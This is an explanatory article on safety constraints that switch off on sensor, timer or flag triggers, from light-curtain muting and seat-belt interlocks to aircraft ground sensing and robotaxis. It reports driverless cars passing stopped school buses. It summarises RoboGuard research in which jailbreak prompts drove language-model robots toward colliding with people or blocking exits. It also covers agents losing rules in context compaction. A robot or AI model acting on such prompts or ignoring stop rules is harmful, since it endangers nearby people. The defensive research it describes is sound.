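# Safety constraints that expire or switch off on external conditions in deployed systems

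## What is a safety constraint that switches itself off?

A safety constraint is a rule or mechanism that stops a system from doing something dangerous or forbidden. Engineers design many constraints to switch off in certain circumstances. A familiar example is the light curtain, a row of light beams between two posts, at the entrance of an automated factory cell. Inside the cell, a robot stacks boxes on pallets behind a fence, and a conveyor carries the pallets in and out through the only opening. The light curtain covers that opening, and the robot stops if anything interrupts a beam. It should stop for a person, but not for the pallets that have to cross the beams all day.

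*Safe material flow* (2023), an article by the light curtain manufacturer SICK, describes the usual solution. Extra sensors along the conveyor detect the approaching pallet, the control system suspends the curtain's stop function, and the function resumes once the pallet has passed. While the curtain is off, the pallet blocks the opening. Engineers use the term muting for this temporary, automatic suspension of a machine's safety function by its own control system. Machinery standards set detailed rules for it.

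The constraint in this example is the rule that the robot stops when something interrupts a beam. Its release condition is the fact that should justify switching it off, which here is that the opening contains a pallet and no people. The control system cannot observe that fact directly, so it relies on a trigger, which is a sensor reading, timer or status flag used as a sign that the release condition holds. A lapse is any period when the constraint is not in force, whether or not anyone intended it. Re-arming means bringing the constraint back into force after a lapse.

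Much of the trouble with such systems comes from the difference between what triggers the switch-off and the condition that is supposed to permit it. The conveyor sensors detect that something is blocking them in a pattern that fits a pallet. A person riding on the pallet, or walking close beside or behind it, can produce the same pattern, and SICK says the sensor layout has to rule out both cases. Wording the rule simply does not prevent this problem. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) states in one sentence that no contact between human and robot may be possible unless the robot is standing still. Engineers can turn a sentence like that into a logical formula and check it. The researchers then deliberately added design flaws to the robot cell's layout and found three scenarios in which a person could collide with the moving robot.

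### Why designers accept the risk

A light curtain that never switched off would be simpler to build and check, but it would stop the robot at every pallet, and workers tend to disable such protections by hand. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey by the German statutory accident insurers, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, with 17.2% defeated temporarily for particular tasks and 10% permanently. The usual reason was that the safeguard slowed a task down or made it impossible, especially during troubleshooting. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French notice about the same survey, puts the resulting injuries at roughly 10,000 a year in Germany.

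The survey also gives some support to the idea that less obstructive protections stay in use longer. Asked about movable guards such as interlocked doors, 45.4% of respondents said that people defeat them frequently or permanently. For protective devices such as light barriers, the figure was 14.9%, which DGUV attributes to their being less of a hindrance. However, these figures are estimates from volunteers whom the insurers recruited at trade fairs and through social media. A light barrier is also less in the way than a door whether or not it has a muting function, so the comparison provides little evidence about muting itself.

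The American seat-belt interlock is a better example because drivers' belt use was counted. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts that from August 1973 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, required new cars to start only if the front belts were latched or pulled out by more than four inches. In a count across six metropolitan areas, 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore a belt, against 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. But luggage or a bag of groceries could register as a passenger on the seat sensors, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, and in some cars a driver could bypass the system by unplugging one connection. A sales leaflet on NHTSA's website offers an override device for $4.98. The gain in belt use shrank as drivers disconnected the interlock, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring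 it. The Transportation Research Board also blames a rushed introduction without proper field trials.

### What switches it off, and for how long

Light curtains and seat-belt interlocks use sensors as triggers, which measure something about present conditions, even if it is the wrong thing. A timer measures only elapsed time. Some washing machines unlock the door a minute or two after the programme ends, on the assumption that the drum has stopped by then, so the door unlocks even if the drum is still turning. The third kind of trigger is a stored flag, a recorded status that stays in memory until something changes it. For example, an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools over many steps, may have permission to deploy code once a record shows that someone approved it. An hour later, the approval may no longer suit the situation, even if it was recorded accurately.

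Designers choose separately how long the constraint stays off. In one design, it is off only while a condition holds. OSHA's *Mechanical power presses*, the US rules for presses that stamp metal, lets employers use, among other safeguards, a device that stops the press when it detects a hand. Employers may mute this device only during the upstroke, when the press is opening. An installer of safety equipment asked OSHA about a 2,000-ton press with a bed so large that people could walk into it. He wanted to add a second light curtain and mute it for most of the stroke, because the tooling would otherwise interrupt the beams. OSHA (1998) replied that muting after the upstroke would violate the standard, since the press could continue straight into the downstroke.

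Other protections switch off after a set time, even if the danger remains. A light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds replaced the seat-belt interlock. A chime is a reminder and hardly a constraint, but it also stops on a timer, even if the driver is still unbelted. In a 1976 test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with the eight-second version wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

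With a maintenance bypass, by contrast, the protection stays off until someone restores it. For example, a technician may disable a door switch to watch a machine run. If nobody enables the switch afterwards, the machine falls into the same category as the 10% in the German survey. DGUV regards this category as especially dangerous because people who don't know about the bypass rely on the protection.

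Real products mix these designs. *EDM muting*, from the documentation of the electric-drive manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive, describes a function that suppresses the fault responses of all the drive's safety subfunctions. A technician can activate it from a keypad. A flag switches the protection off, and a clock switches it back on after a period that the user sets between 1 and 60 minutes. The suppression ends early if the connection to the keypad is lost. A new suppression can begin only after every source that requested the last one has withdrawn its request, so a request left on cannot start another.

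### False release and missed release

A system that uses a trigger to detect whether a release condition holds can make two kinds of error. In a false release, the constraint is off even though the condition does not hold, as when the light curtain is muted and a person walks in. In a missed release, the constraint stays on even though the condition holds, as when the robot stops for an ordinary pallet.

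| | Release condition holds | Release condition does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint off | Correct release | False release |
| Constraint on | Missed release | Normal protection |

Suppose the control system condenses its evidence into a single number x and switches the constraint off when x exceeds a threshold t. The rate of false releases is the probability that x > t when the condition does not hold, and the rate of missed releases is the probability that x ≤ t when it does. Raising t never increases the first rate or decreases the second, so with the same evidence no change to t improves both. This trade-off is usual but not inevitable, because better evidence can lower both rates by distinguishing the two cases more clearly. For example, SICK sells light curtains that recognise the width, number and spacing of objects, and so can distinguish a car-body carrier from a person without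 suspending the detection of people.

Needless stops are a problem in quite different machines. *Light curtain options for high efficiency pallet handling*, an article on muting arrangements, warns that additional sensors raise the risk of downtime from false trips, though it also promotes a curtain that needs none. The hazard table in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) recommends confidence filtering so that a misheard word does not stop the robot needlessly. The same table lists aggressive filtering as a cause of late fault detection, in which the robot's motion or the X-ray exposure continues for longer than is safe. It rates the needless stop as a low risk and the late detection as a high one, which is a reason to tolerate a fair number of needless stops.

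On the road, it is less obvious which error is worse, a missed release that holds a car too long or a false release that lets it go too soon. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, that the requests piled up, and that the delayed answers added to the congestion. These delays were missed releases on a large scale. The company's remedy is to give the cars information about outages so that they cross "more decisively". Good information could reduce missed releases without adding false ones, but merely making the cars bolder would not. Waymo gives no error rates that would show which of these the change achieves. Permissive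 errors are also a concern for this fleet, since a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, lists failures to stop for school buses among the fleet's recent incidents.

Language models show the pattern too. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave 12 models multiple-choice scenarios in which one action was the safe one, then added a fact that made it harmful. For instance, waiting is normally safer than killing an unknown computer process, but not once the process is encrypting a file server. On average, the models stuck to the old action in 32.4% of the scenarios they had first answered correctly, compared with 15.1% for everyday commonsense questions with a similar twist. Choi and Kwon also varied the label on the new fact for seven of the models, which persisted in 25.0% of cases with no label and 44.4% with the label "unverified". Some of that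 persistence is defensible, since a model that drops a rule on any unverified claim is easy to trick, but it also leads to more missed releases when the claim is true.

### Interlocks and the meaning of "fail-safe"

An interlock is a device that keeps a machine from operating until a required condition holds, such as a guard door being closed. In chemical plants, the word also covers automatic protections that act when a measured quantity passes a limit. *OperAItor* (2026) has AI agents run a simulated plant with eleven of these protections. Each interlock monitors one process variable and overrides the agents' commands when the variable reaches a threshold. It releases control only when a separate reset condition is met, so that it does not switch rapidly on and off near the limit. The agents cannot change the thresholds or bypass the overrides. The interlocks use the true state of the simulated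 process, while the ordinary controls receive measurements that may be noisy or biased. The interlocks therefore trigger and release exactly when the process meets the set conditions, which no physical sensor can guarantee. Even so, an interlock may command a valve to open fully while a fault in the vent keeps the pressure from escaping.

A design is fail-safe if its own failure leaves the system in a state that does minimal harm. Air brakes on trains are the standard example, because a loss of air pressure applies them. For a constraint with a trigger, this means a dead sensor or a cut wire should leave the constraint on. OSHA requires this of the hand-detecting devices on presses. A fault in the device must not prevent the press from stopping, and must prevent the next stroke until someone corrects the fault. The principle works well here because a stopped press injures nobody. Wrongly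 keeping the constraint on wastes production time, while wrongly releasing it can result in a worker losing a hand.

When a system can injure someone by failing either way, calling it "fail-safe" does not specify which way it should fail. An electric door lock that opens in a power cut lets people escape from a fire but also lets intruders in. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) describes a harder case. The classic safe stop cuts the power, and a walking humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The paper's test cell therefore has a light curtain that commands the robot to stand still and keep its balance. The robot may move again only after an operator has cleared the opening and acknowledged the stop. Standing still depends on the robot's balancing software, for which nobody has yet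 established a certified failure rate.

A robotaxi that stops when in doubt raises the same difficulty, because whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops and who needs the road. It may stop in front of a fire engine, for example. After the San Francisco power cut, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of cars could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the regulator had identified a pattern of such interference and was demanding that manufacturers fix it.

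### Lapses that nobody intended

ABB, a maker of industrial controllers, describes muting as "the intended suppression of the safety function". Many lapses are unintended, as when a sensor drifts out of line or a technician forgets to remove a bypass. An AI agent can also lose a rule during context compaction, when software saves space by replacing the older part of the agent's working text with a short summary that may omit the rule. This kind of loss involves no release condition to check it against, so it needs a different remedy from a bad trigger. Intended switching and accidental loss belong to the same subject because the distinction matters much less to the people nearby. Someone who reaches into the robot's cell during a lapse faces the same moving arm either way, and may be unable to tell that the curtain is off.

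## How do factory robots suspend a protection safely?

A muted light curtain won't stop the robot when a person crosses it, so the control system has to mute it for pallets only and restore it promptly. Siemens' *Sequential Muting of a Light Curtain with S7-1500* (2021), an example program for the company's industrial controllers, does this with four ordinary photoelectric sensors along the conveyor. An incoming pallet passes, in order, sensors A and B outside the curtain, the curtain itself, and sensors C and D inside it.

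### One muting cycle

1. The pallet interrupts A and then B. If B responds within a set time after A, the controller mutes the curtain and lights a lamp.
2. The pallet enters the curtain's beams, and the machine keeps running.
3. The pallet interrupts C and then D, again within a set time. All four sensors must detect it at once before A clears.
4. The back of the pallet passes A, B and the curtain.
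5. The back of the pallet passes C. Muting ends, which re-arms the curtain while the pallet is still in front of D.

An outgoing pallet triggers the sensors in reverse order. In either direction, a pallet must be at least as long as the distance from A to D so that all four sensors can detect it at once. If the signals come in the wrong order or too slowly, the controller ends the muting and stops the conveyor and the machine. They can restart only when the curtain and all four sensors are clear and someone has acknowledged the error.

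A cheaper arrangement uses two sensors with crossed beams. Muting starts when a load interrupts both beams and ends as soon as either one clears. Siemens advises placing the crossing point just inside the curtain, because a person standing there could interrupt both beams. Anyone approaching from outside then reaches the curtain first and stops the machine. The two-sensor version checks less, however. According to ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*, its controller can't identify which way the load is moving and accepts signals in any order once muting has begun.

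### What each requirement prevents

The standard IEC 61496-1 covers the light curtain, IEC 62046 covers its use on a machine, and ISO 13849-1 covers the control circuits behind it. ABB's manuals quote many of the muting clauses, but ABB's *Configuration and programming* quotes IEC 62046 from a 2005 edition. The later edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2018), updated the muting requirements, so the older clauses are a better guide to the reasoning than to the current wording.

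| Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| At least two independent signals start muting | One stuck sensor switches the curtain off |
| The signals come in the right order and within a time limit | A person or stray object passes for a pallet |
| Muting cannot start once the curtain has tripped | An arriving pallet cancels a stop that a person caused |
| Muting ends when the first of two ending signals changes | One stuck sensor keeps the curtain off |
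| Muting has a maximum duration | A jammed pallet keeps the curtain off |
| An error locks the machine until someone resets it | The machine restarts by itself with a person inside |
| An indicator shows that muting is active | People rely on a curtain that is off |

According to ABB, the muting sensors don't have to be fail-safe because the safety comes from combining them. The combination is safe only if the sensors fail independently. Dust covering both lenses, or a loose bracket holding both sensors, could make them fail at the same time.

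The end of muting must not depend only on the curtain becoming clear. If it did, a person walking in directly behind a pallet would keep the beams interrupted, and the curtain would stay muted until they were through. If the sensors end the muting instead, the curtain stops the machine when a person is still in the beams.

The 2005 text recommends a time limit of at most 4 seconds between paired sensors, and ABB's software rejects any higher value. If the sensors are 25 cm apart, a 4-second limit accepts anything moving faster than about 6 cm per second. A pallet on a conveyor running at 30 cm per second covers that distance in less than one second, so a much tighter limit would work and would reject more of the patterns that people produce. The spacing of the sensors matters too, and the 2018 edition includes a drawing of how to position them so that a person's body doesn't start the muting.

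People may also deliberately imitate a pallet, for example by holding something in front of the sensors. IEC 62046 requires protection against foreseeable manipulation, as Automation Magazine's *The Leuze path to a safe solution* notes. One method is an extra signal from the machine's control system that permits muting only when a pallet is due, so blocking the sensors at any other time does not suspend the protection.

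ISO 13849-1 covers the circuit that runs the muting logic, because correct logic is of little use if the circuit can fail unnoticed. SICK explains that the required risk reduction determines how robust the circuit must be. The standard also covers the manual reset. Phoenix Contact's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* notes that the reset should take effect when the operator releases the button. That way, a button jammed in the pressed position cannot reset the machine. The same document says that the company's own muting software responds to the press instead, so engineers who want to comply have to add a separate reset module. The muting logic uses four on-off sensors and a few timers, which makes it small enough to check formally.

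### Getting a stuck pallet out

After a muting error, the pallet may be blocking the light curtain's beams. The machine cannot restart while the beams are blocked, so the conveyor cannot move the pallet out of the way. A manual override lets an operator move the pallet while the curtain is off.

In the Siemens program, the operator presses the acknowledgement button twice within four seconds and holds it down. This lets the conveyor run but leaves the processing machine stopped. The override ends when the operator releases the button, when all four sensors are clear, or when the maximum muting time runs out. The operator must then acknowledge the original error before production can resume.

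Phoenix Contact describes similar conditions from the 2008 edition of IEC 62046. The override is available only if a muting sensor is active or something is interrupting the curtain, and never during other dangerous faults. The button or key must spring back when released, and must be next to an emergency stop, in a place with an unobstructed view of the danger zone. An override relies on the operator's judgement that the zone is empty instead of on the sensors. A person can recognise another person much better than four photoelectric sensors can, but may look away or tape the button down, so the override also has a time limit. In Phoenix Contact's software, the engineer sets the maximum duration in advance, and the clock starts when the operator requests the override.

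### How often would a crossing meet no protection?

Suppose pallets 1.2 m long move at 0.3 m per second, and sensors B and C are 0.6 m apart with the curtain halfway between them. Muting starts when the front of the pallet reaches B and ends when the back leaves C. In that time the pallet travels 1.8 m, so the curtain is off for 6 seconds. With 60 pallets an hour, it is off for 360 seconds an hour, or 10% of the time. If a person crosses the opening at a random moment once every two days, the curtain will be off for one crossing every 20 days on average.

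This estimate is too pessimistic in one way, because the pallet fills the opening for 4 of the 6 seconds. A person can get through only in the other 2, just ahead of the pallet or just behind it. Counting only those seconds gives one unprotected crossing in 60 days. Placing B and C 0.3 m apart would reduce the 2 seconds to 1, giving one unprotected crossing in 120 days. SICK's requirement that the sensor layout exclude people beside or behind the pallet therefore measurably reduces the risk.

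However, people don't cross at random. A worker who follows pallets in to straighten their loads crosses when the curtain is likely to be off. If every crossing were like this and well timed, the rate could approach one unprotected crossing every two days, the same as with no curtain.

The other requirements don't improve the ordinary cycle, but they keep faults from making it much worse:

- **Independent signals:** If one sensor could mute the curtain alone and then stuck, the curtain would be off all the time.
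- **Maximum duration:** ABB's software accepts any limit up to 120 minutes. With that setting, a pallet stuck for two hours would raise the curtain's time off from 10% to 17.5% on a line that runs all day and night. With a limit of 8 seconds, the same jam would add only 2 seconds.
- **Indicator:** The lamp doesn't shorten the lapse at all. It helps only if people notice it and wait.

Re-arming a light curtain also doesn't protect a person who has already gone through it. A vertical curtain across an opening detects people only in its beams, not elsewhere in the cell, so IEC 62046 lists detecting entry and detecting continued presence as separate functions. Someone who enters during a lapse of a few seconds can remain beside a moving robot for much longer.

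### Limits that change with a scanner's reading

A laser scanner that sweeps the floor can detect someone who is already inside. It also allows the robot to slow down when a person enters an outer zone and stop only if they come closer. Here the constraint is the reduced speed limit, the release condition is an empty zone, and the trigger is the scanner's reading.

Slowing down helps because it shortens the stopping time. SICK gives the standard formula for the minimum distance between the protective device and the danger:

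S = K × T + C

The minimum safe distance is S = (K × T) + C, where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time the whole system needs to stop, and C is an allowance for reaching past or over the device. If a person walks at 1.6 m per second and the robot needs 0.8 seconds to stop, S is 1.28 m plus C. If a lower speed cuts the robot's stopping time to 0.3 seconds, S falls to 0.48 m plus C, and a person can safely work much closer. The shorter distance is unsafe if the robot is still moving fast when it should have slowed down, which can happen if an object hides the person from the scanner or an attacker fakes the scanner's reading.

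The limit may also depend on where the robot is. In *SafeMove2*, a question on a forum for robot programmers, dave992 describes a cell with two zones for the robot's movement. The robot may run at full speed in the inner zone but should keep to 500 mm per second in the outer zone, and should stop if it leaves the outer zone. The designer wanted the speed limit to switch on when the robot left the inner zone, but the safety software couldn't use one of its own signals to activate another of its functions. The workaround was a second, higher-priority speed limit for the inner zone, set far above any speed the robot could reach, so that the robot would always have a limit but the one in the inner zone would have no effect.

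ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, previously separate guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace. One method, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to keep far enough from a person to stop before contact, so the permitted speed depends on the measured distance. The revision also refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", because a robot that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when holding a knife. On mobile robots, the safety zones move with the robot. ARM Institute's *Adaptive Guarding* describes a project, completed in 2026, to adjust these zones to the robot's location, speed and path.

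### Protections that workers switch off themselves

None of these rules help if workers defeat the whole device. DGUV reports that in the German survey discussed earlier, 63.3% of respondents said this happens during troubleshooting, 52.1% during setup and adjustment, and 51.1% during repair. In all three tasks, workers often need to watch the machine move at close range. If the manufacturer provides no safe way to do so, they have a reason to disable the safeguard. A hold-to-run control like the one for stuck pallets gives them a legitimate alternative that suspends the protection only while they hold the control.

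It isn't clear that the problem has become much smaller. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), from HVBG, a predecessor of the same insurers' association, estimated its extent because no reliable figures existed. According to DGUV, about 1,000 experts put the share of affected stationary machines at 37% or more. The later survey's overall estimate is lower, at 27.2%, and 57.3% of its respondents thought that defeating had declined over ten years. But DGUV describes the 2006 study as one of metalworking machines, so the closest comparison is with the later estimate for wood and metal firms alone, which is 39.6% and shows no decline. Both surveys rely on experts' impressions, so neither can establish a trend.

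Just over half of the respondents (50.7%) said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in their company or one they supervised. Where superiors tolerated defeated safeguards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had them, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage workers to defeat safeguards, but managers may also tolerate the practice more where badly designed machines make it common.

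The data on injuries are weaker. Of the respondents, 25.7% reported that a defeated safeguard had led to an accident, and another 27.1% reported at least a near accident. These figures count respondents, so they are of little use for estimating the risk per machine. EUROGIP adds that some of the roughly 10,000 injuries a year attributed to defeating safeguards are fatal.

### Robots run by language models

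Engineers who design a muting system know in advance what a pallet looks like and where it will arrive. But a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may have to navigate an unfamiliar office where nobody has listed the dangerous actions. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) describes RoboGuard, which derives the specific constraints from the robot's current map.

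The designer first gives RoboGuard a few general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a description of the robot's possible actions. The robot builds a map of rooms, objects and people as it moves. A language model separate from the one that plans the robot's actions reads the map and works out what each rule requires there. It never receives the user's instructions, which makes it harder to manipulate. It writes its conclusions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. If the map contains a person, one formula might be:

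G(¬goto(person_1))

This formula means that the robot may never go to person 1. A formula for a doorway might instead let the robot enter only if it later leaves. A conventional program then checks the planned actions against all the formulas together and replaces a plan that violates them with one that doesn't.

To test this, Ravichandran and colleagues used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety training. The harmful tasks included blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. In simulation, a program that writes and refines such prompts succeeded in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could also inspect the map and RoboGuard's internal state. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests that had succeeded without it. Those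 requests were rewordings of seven tasks, so they were not independent. Even with 35 independent requests, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

The formal check guarantees only that the plan obeys the formulas, which may be wrong or incomplete. When the researchers told the model to write the formulas without first reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. In one example without that reasoning, the model left out the rule against approaching a person who was on the map.

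A wrong map causes a more basic problem. In one demonstration, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard produced no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard produced a constraint and blocked the next plan. This worked only because the robot detected the person in time. If it misses someone, RoboGuard has no constraint about that person, however good its reasoning is. The robot can't then choose the person as a destination, but it can still drive to where they are standing. Its ordinary obstacle avoidance may or may not prevent a collision.

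Ravichandran and colleagues name RoboGuard's dependence on an accurate and current map as a main limitation. The attacks they tested worked through prompts and didn't corrupt the map, so the attacks' low success rates don't measure this risk. RoboGuard is also less cautious by default than a light curtain, which stops the machine if it fails, because RoboGuard permits movement when the map is empty. Treating every unmapped area as occupied would be safer, but the robot could then hardly explore.

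### When the last observation is old

Language models can also be slow to judge a scene. *LEASH* (2026), which describes a system of safety checks for robots run by AI agents, found that the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per check. A person walking at 1.6 m per second covers 32 m in 20 seconds. Each task also needed ten or more checks. The system instead uses faster models that only return a score or choose between set answers.

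*WAtcher* (2026) compares general-purpose models with Safe-Guard, a monitor built for robot manipulation. With all the available inputs, the general-purpose models took a median of 21 to 48 seconds per request, while Safe-Guard added 32 milliseconds to each decision. GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose model, detected 43 of 57 hazards, compared with 36 for Safe-Guard, but it also raised an alarm in 27% of safe situations, compared with 9% for Safe-Guard. If GPT-6-Astra answered in time, it would therefore suspend a protection in fewer unsafe situations but leave it on in more safe ones.

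Even a fast camera system's judgement can become outdated between checks. Suppose the system identifies an object near a robot arm as a box, and a hand replaces the box before the next check. Relying on the latest judgement until a new one arrives keeps the arm moving, but may bring it too close to the hand. The system could instead treat every object as a person, but then the arm may never get past a box left in its way.

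A compromise is to make the safety margin depend on the age of the observation. The controller keeps an estimate p of how likely the object is to be a person. Between observations, p moves from its last value p₁ towards a cautious default p₀:

p(t) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the age of the observation and τ sets how quickly the controller stops relying on it. Suppose the margin is 2 cm when the object is certainly a box and 10 cm when it is certainly a person, and varies linearly with p in between. If p has a default of 0.8 and equals 0.1 just after the system identifies a box, and τ is 1 second, the margin starts at 2.8 cm and grows to 6.3 cm after one second and 8.1 cm after three.

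If the last observation identified a person, though, p starts above the default and the margin shrinks slightly with age, so the default has to be cautious enough to protect a hand. The controller must also count age from the moment the camera took the picture. If it starts counting when the answer arrives, it treats old evidence as new, and with these settings a judgement that took 20 seconds would already be worthless when it arrived. The method also needs an object to apply the margin to, so it can't protect a person the camera has missed entirely.

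## What happens when a sensor misreads the condition?

Some of an airliner's protections should work only on the ground and others only in flight, so its systems have to detect which state the aircraft is in. They usually rely on the landing gear, whose legs compress under the aircraft's weight. Mistaking either state for the other can be fatal. In Madrid in 2008, a warning meant for pilots on the ground did not sound during take-off. In Warsaw in 1993, a lock meant to apply only in flight stayed on after touchdown.

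### A silent take-off warning

The crew of Spanair flight 5022, an MD-82 bound for Gran Canaria, broke off their first departure because the outside air temperature reading was far too high. According to Lacagnina's (2012) summary of the official report, they taxied back to have the problem fixed and set out again after an hour's delay. They then skipped checklist items and forgot to extend the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide enough lift at low speed. The aircraft stalled shortly after leaving the ground. The crash killed 154 of the 172 people on board, according to CIAIAC, the Spanish commission that investigated it.

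An MD-82 has a warning system that should sound when the pilots begin a take-off with the flaps or slats in the wrong position. A relay, an electrically operated switch with one position for "on the ground" and another for "in flight", turns the system off once the aircraft is in the air. According to SKYbrary's *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, the same relay controlled the air temperature probe's heater, which should run only in flight.

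Suppose the relay sticks in the in-flight position while the aircraft is at the gate. The heater then warms the probe, and the pilots see a high temperature. The take-off warning is also off, but they see no sign of that. This would explain both the initial heating fault and the warning's later failure to sound. SKYbrary reports many earlier cases in the worldwide fleet in which the take-off warning failed alongside the same heating fault.

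The warning on Spanair 5022 did not sound during the take-off run in Madrid, and the commission found that the reason "could not be reliably established", according to the accident database Aviation Safety Network. A relay fault has the most circumstantial support, but the warning system may have failed for some other reason, so this is only a probable false release. The commission also found that poor coordination between the pilots contributed to the accident, because it let them depart from their procedures when interruptions disturbed their preparations.

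If the relay was at fault, repairing or disabling the heater would have removed the symptom but left the warning off. Signs of such a fault can appear well before a flight. CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007* (2009) describes an earlier incident in which the aircraft landed normally. The crew then telephoned maintenance staff in Madrid and learned that the circuit breaker for the "left ground control relay" had tripped on the same aircraft the day before.

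### Brakes that stayed locked

After touchdown, an airliner slows down partly with wing panels called spoilers, which rise to reduce lift, and with thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Both would be dangerous in the air, so the Airbus A320 keeps them locked until its computer registers a landing. The lock is the safety constraint, and it is meant to release when the aircraft is on the ground.

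On 14 September 1993, controllers warned Lufthansa flight 2904, which was approaching Warsaw, of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The pilots flew faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed, and touched down very lightly. The left landing-gear leg did not compress far enough for the computer to register a landing. The spoilers and reversers came out about 9 seconds late, according to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, published by the RVS research group at Bielefeld University. An aircraft rolling at 70 m per second covers 630 m in 9 seconds.

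The A320 ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank, then burned. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* lists two deaths among the 70 people on board. According to RVS, those killed were the first officer and a passenger overcome by smoke. Both pilots had long experience on the A320, and the first officer was a training captain monitoring his colleague's return to work after an illness.

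Warsaw was a missed release, because the lock stayed on although the aircraft had landed. The two accidents involved different aircraft, but the protections depend on the same fact and need opposite things from it:

| Error in the reading | Take-off warning | Spoilers and reversers |
|---|---|---|
| "In flight" while on the ground | Off when needed (false release) | Locked when needed (missed release) |
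| "On the ground" while in flight | May sound needlessly (missed release) | Free to deploy (false release) |

No single default is safe for a failed aircraft ground sensor. If engineers treat a failed sensor as reading "on the ground", the take-off warning still works, but the thrust reversers are no longer locked in flight. Each protection needs its own default for a failed sensor, which is difficult to arrange when several share one relay.

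### A robotaxi and a school bus

A robotaxi has to interpret a more complicated scene than a sensor that detects whether a landing-gear leg is compressed. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. For the car, the constraint is to stay still, and the release condition is that the bus has switched off its red lights and folded in its stop arms, the signs that swing out from its side.

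The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not regulate, has published a preliminary account of one failure in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence for the morning of 12 January 2026:

1. At about 7:55, a westbound school bus stops on a road with no central divider to pick up students. Its red lights are flashing and both stop arms are out.
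2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way is the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three passenger vehicles pass the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sends its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another passenger vehicle passes the bus.
6. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
7. The Waymo car drives past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a passenger vehicle behind it follows.

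There was no crash. The morning was clear and dry, so bad weather does not explain the worker's answer. The NTSB has not said what the worker could see. A flashing light is dark part of the time, so a still image can make it look switched off, but a still would not hide the stop arms. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is premature, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

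Even if the worker simply made a mistake, the design allowed that one mistake to set the car moving. The software had already stopped for the bus, and a one-word answer was enough to end the stop. The wording of the question also made errors more likely to be dangerous. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" released the car. A worker who couldn't make out the lights might well have answered "No". If the question had been "Has the bus switched off its lights and folded in its arms?", the same doubtful "No" would have kept the car stopped. A careless "Yes" could still release it, but changing the wording would take almost no effort.

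The passing traffic was also poor evidence of whether the car had to stop for the school bus, because Austin's school district has reported thousands of illegal passes in the school year, most of them by human drivers. Other drivers' behaviour can be useful evidence at a dark traffic light, where the question is whose turn it is. It isn't known whether the other vehicles influenced the car's software or the remote worker.

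### The recall and the incidents after it

By then Waymo had recalled its cars over how they drove near school buses. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached a bus from a side street and stopped. The car then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side of the bus past the stop arm.

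Waymo explained the problem in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path. The features were older, but this behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users will do.

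By this account, the cars had recognised the school bus and were yielding to it. They moved off because of a second rule, against blocking others, whose trigger did not depend on whether children were still boarding. One of Waymo's later recalls involved a similar conflict. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed drives into freeway construction zones to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

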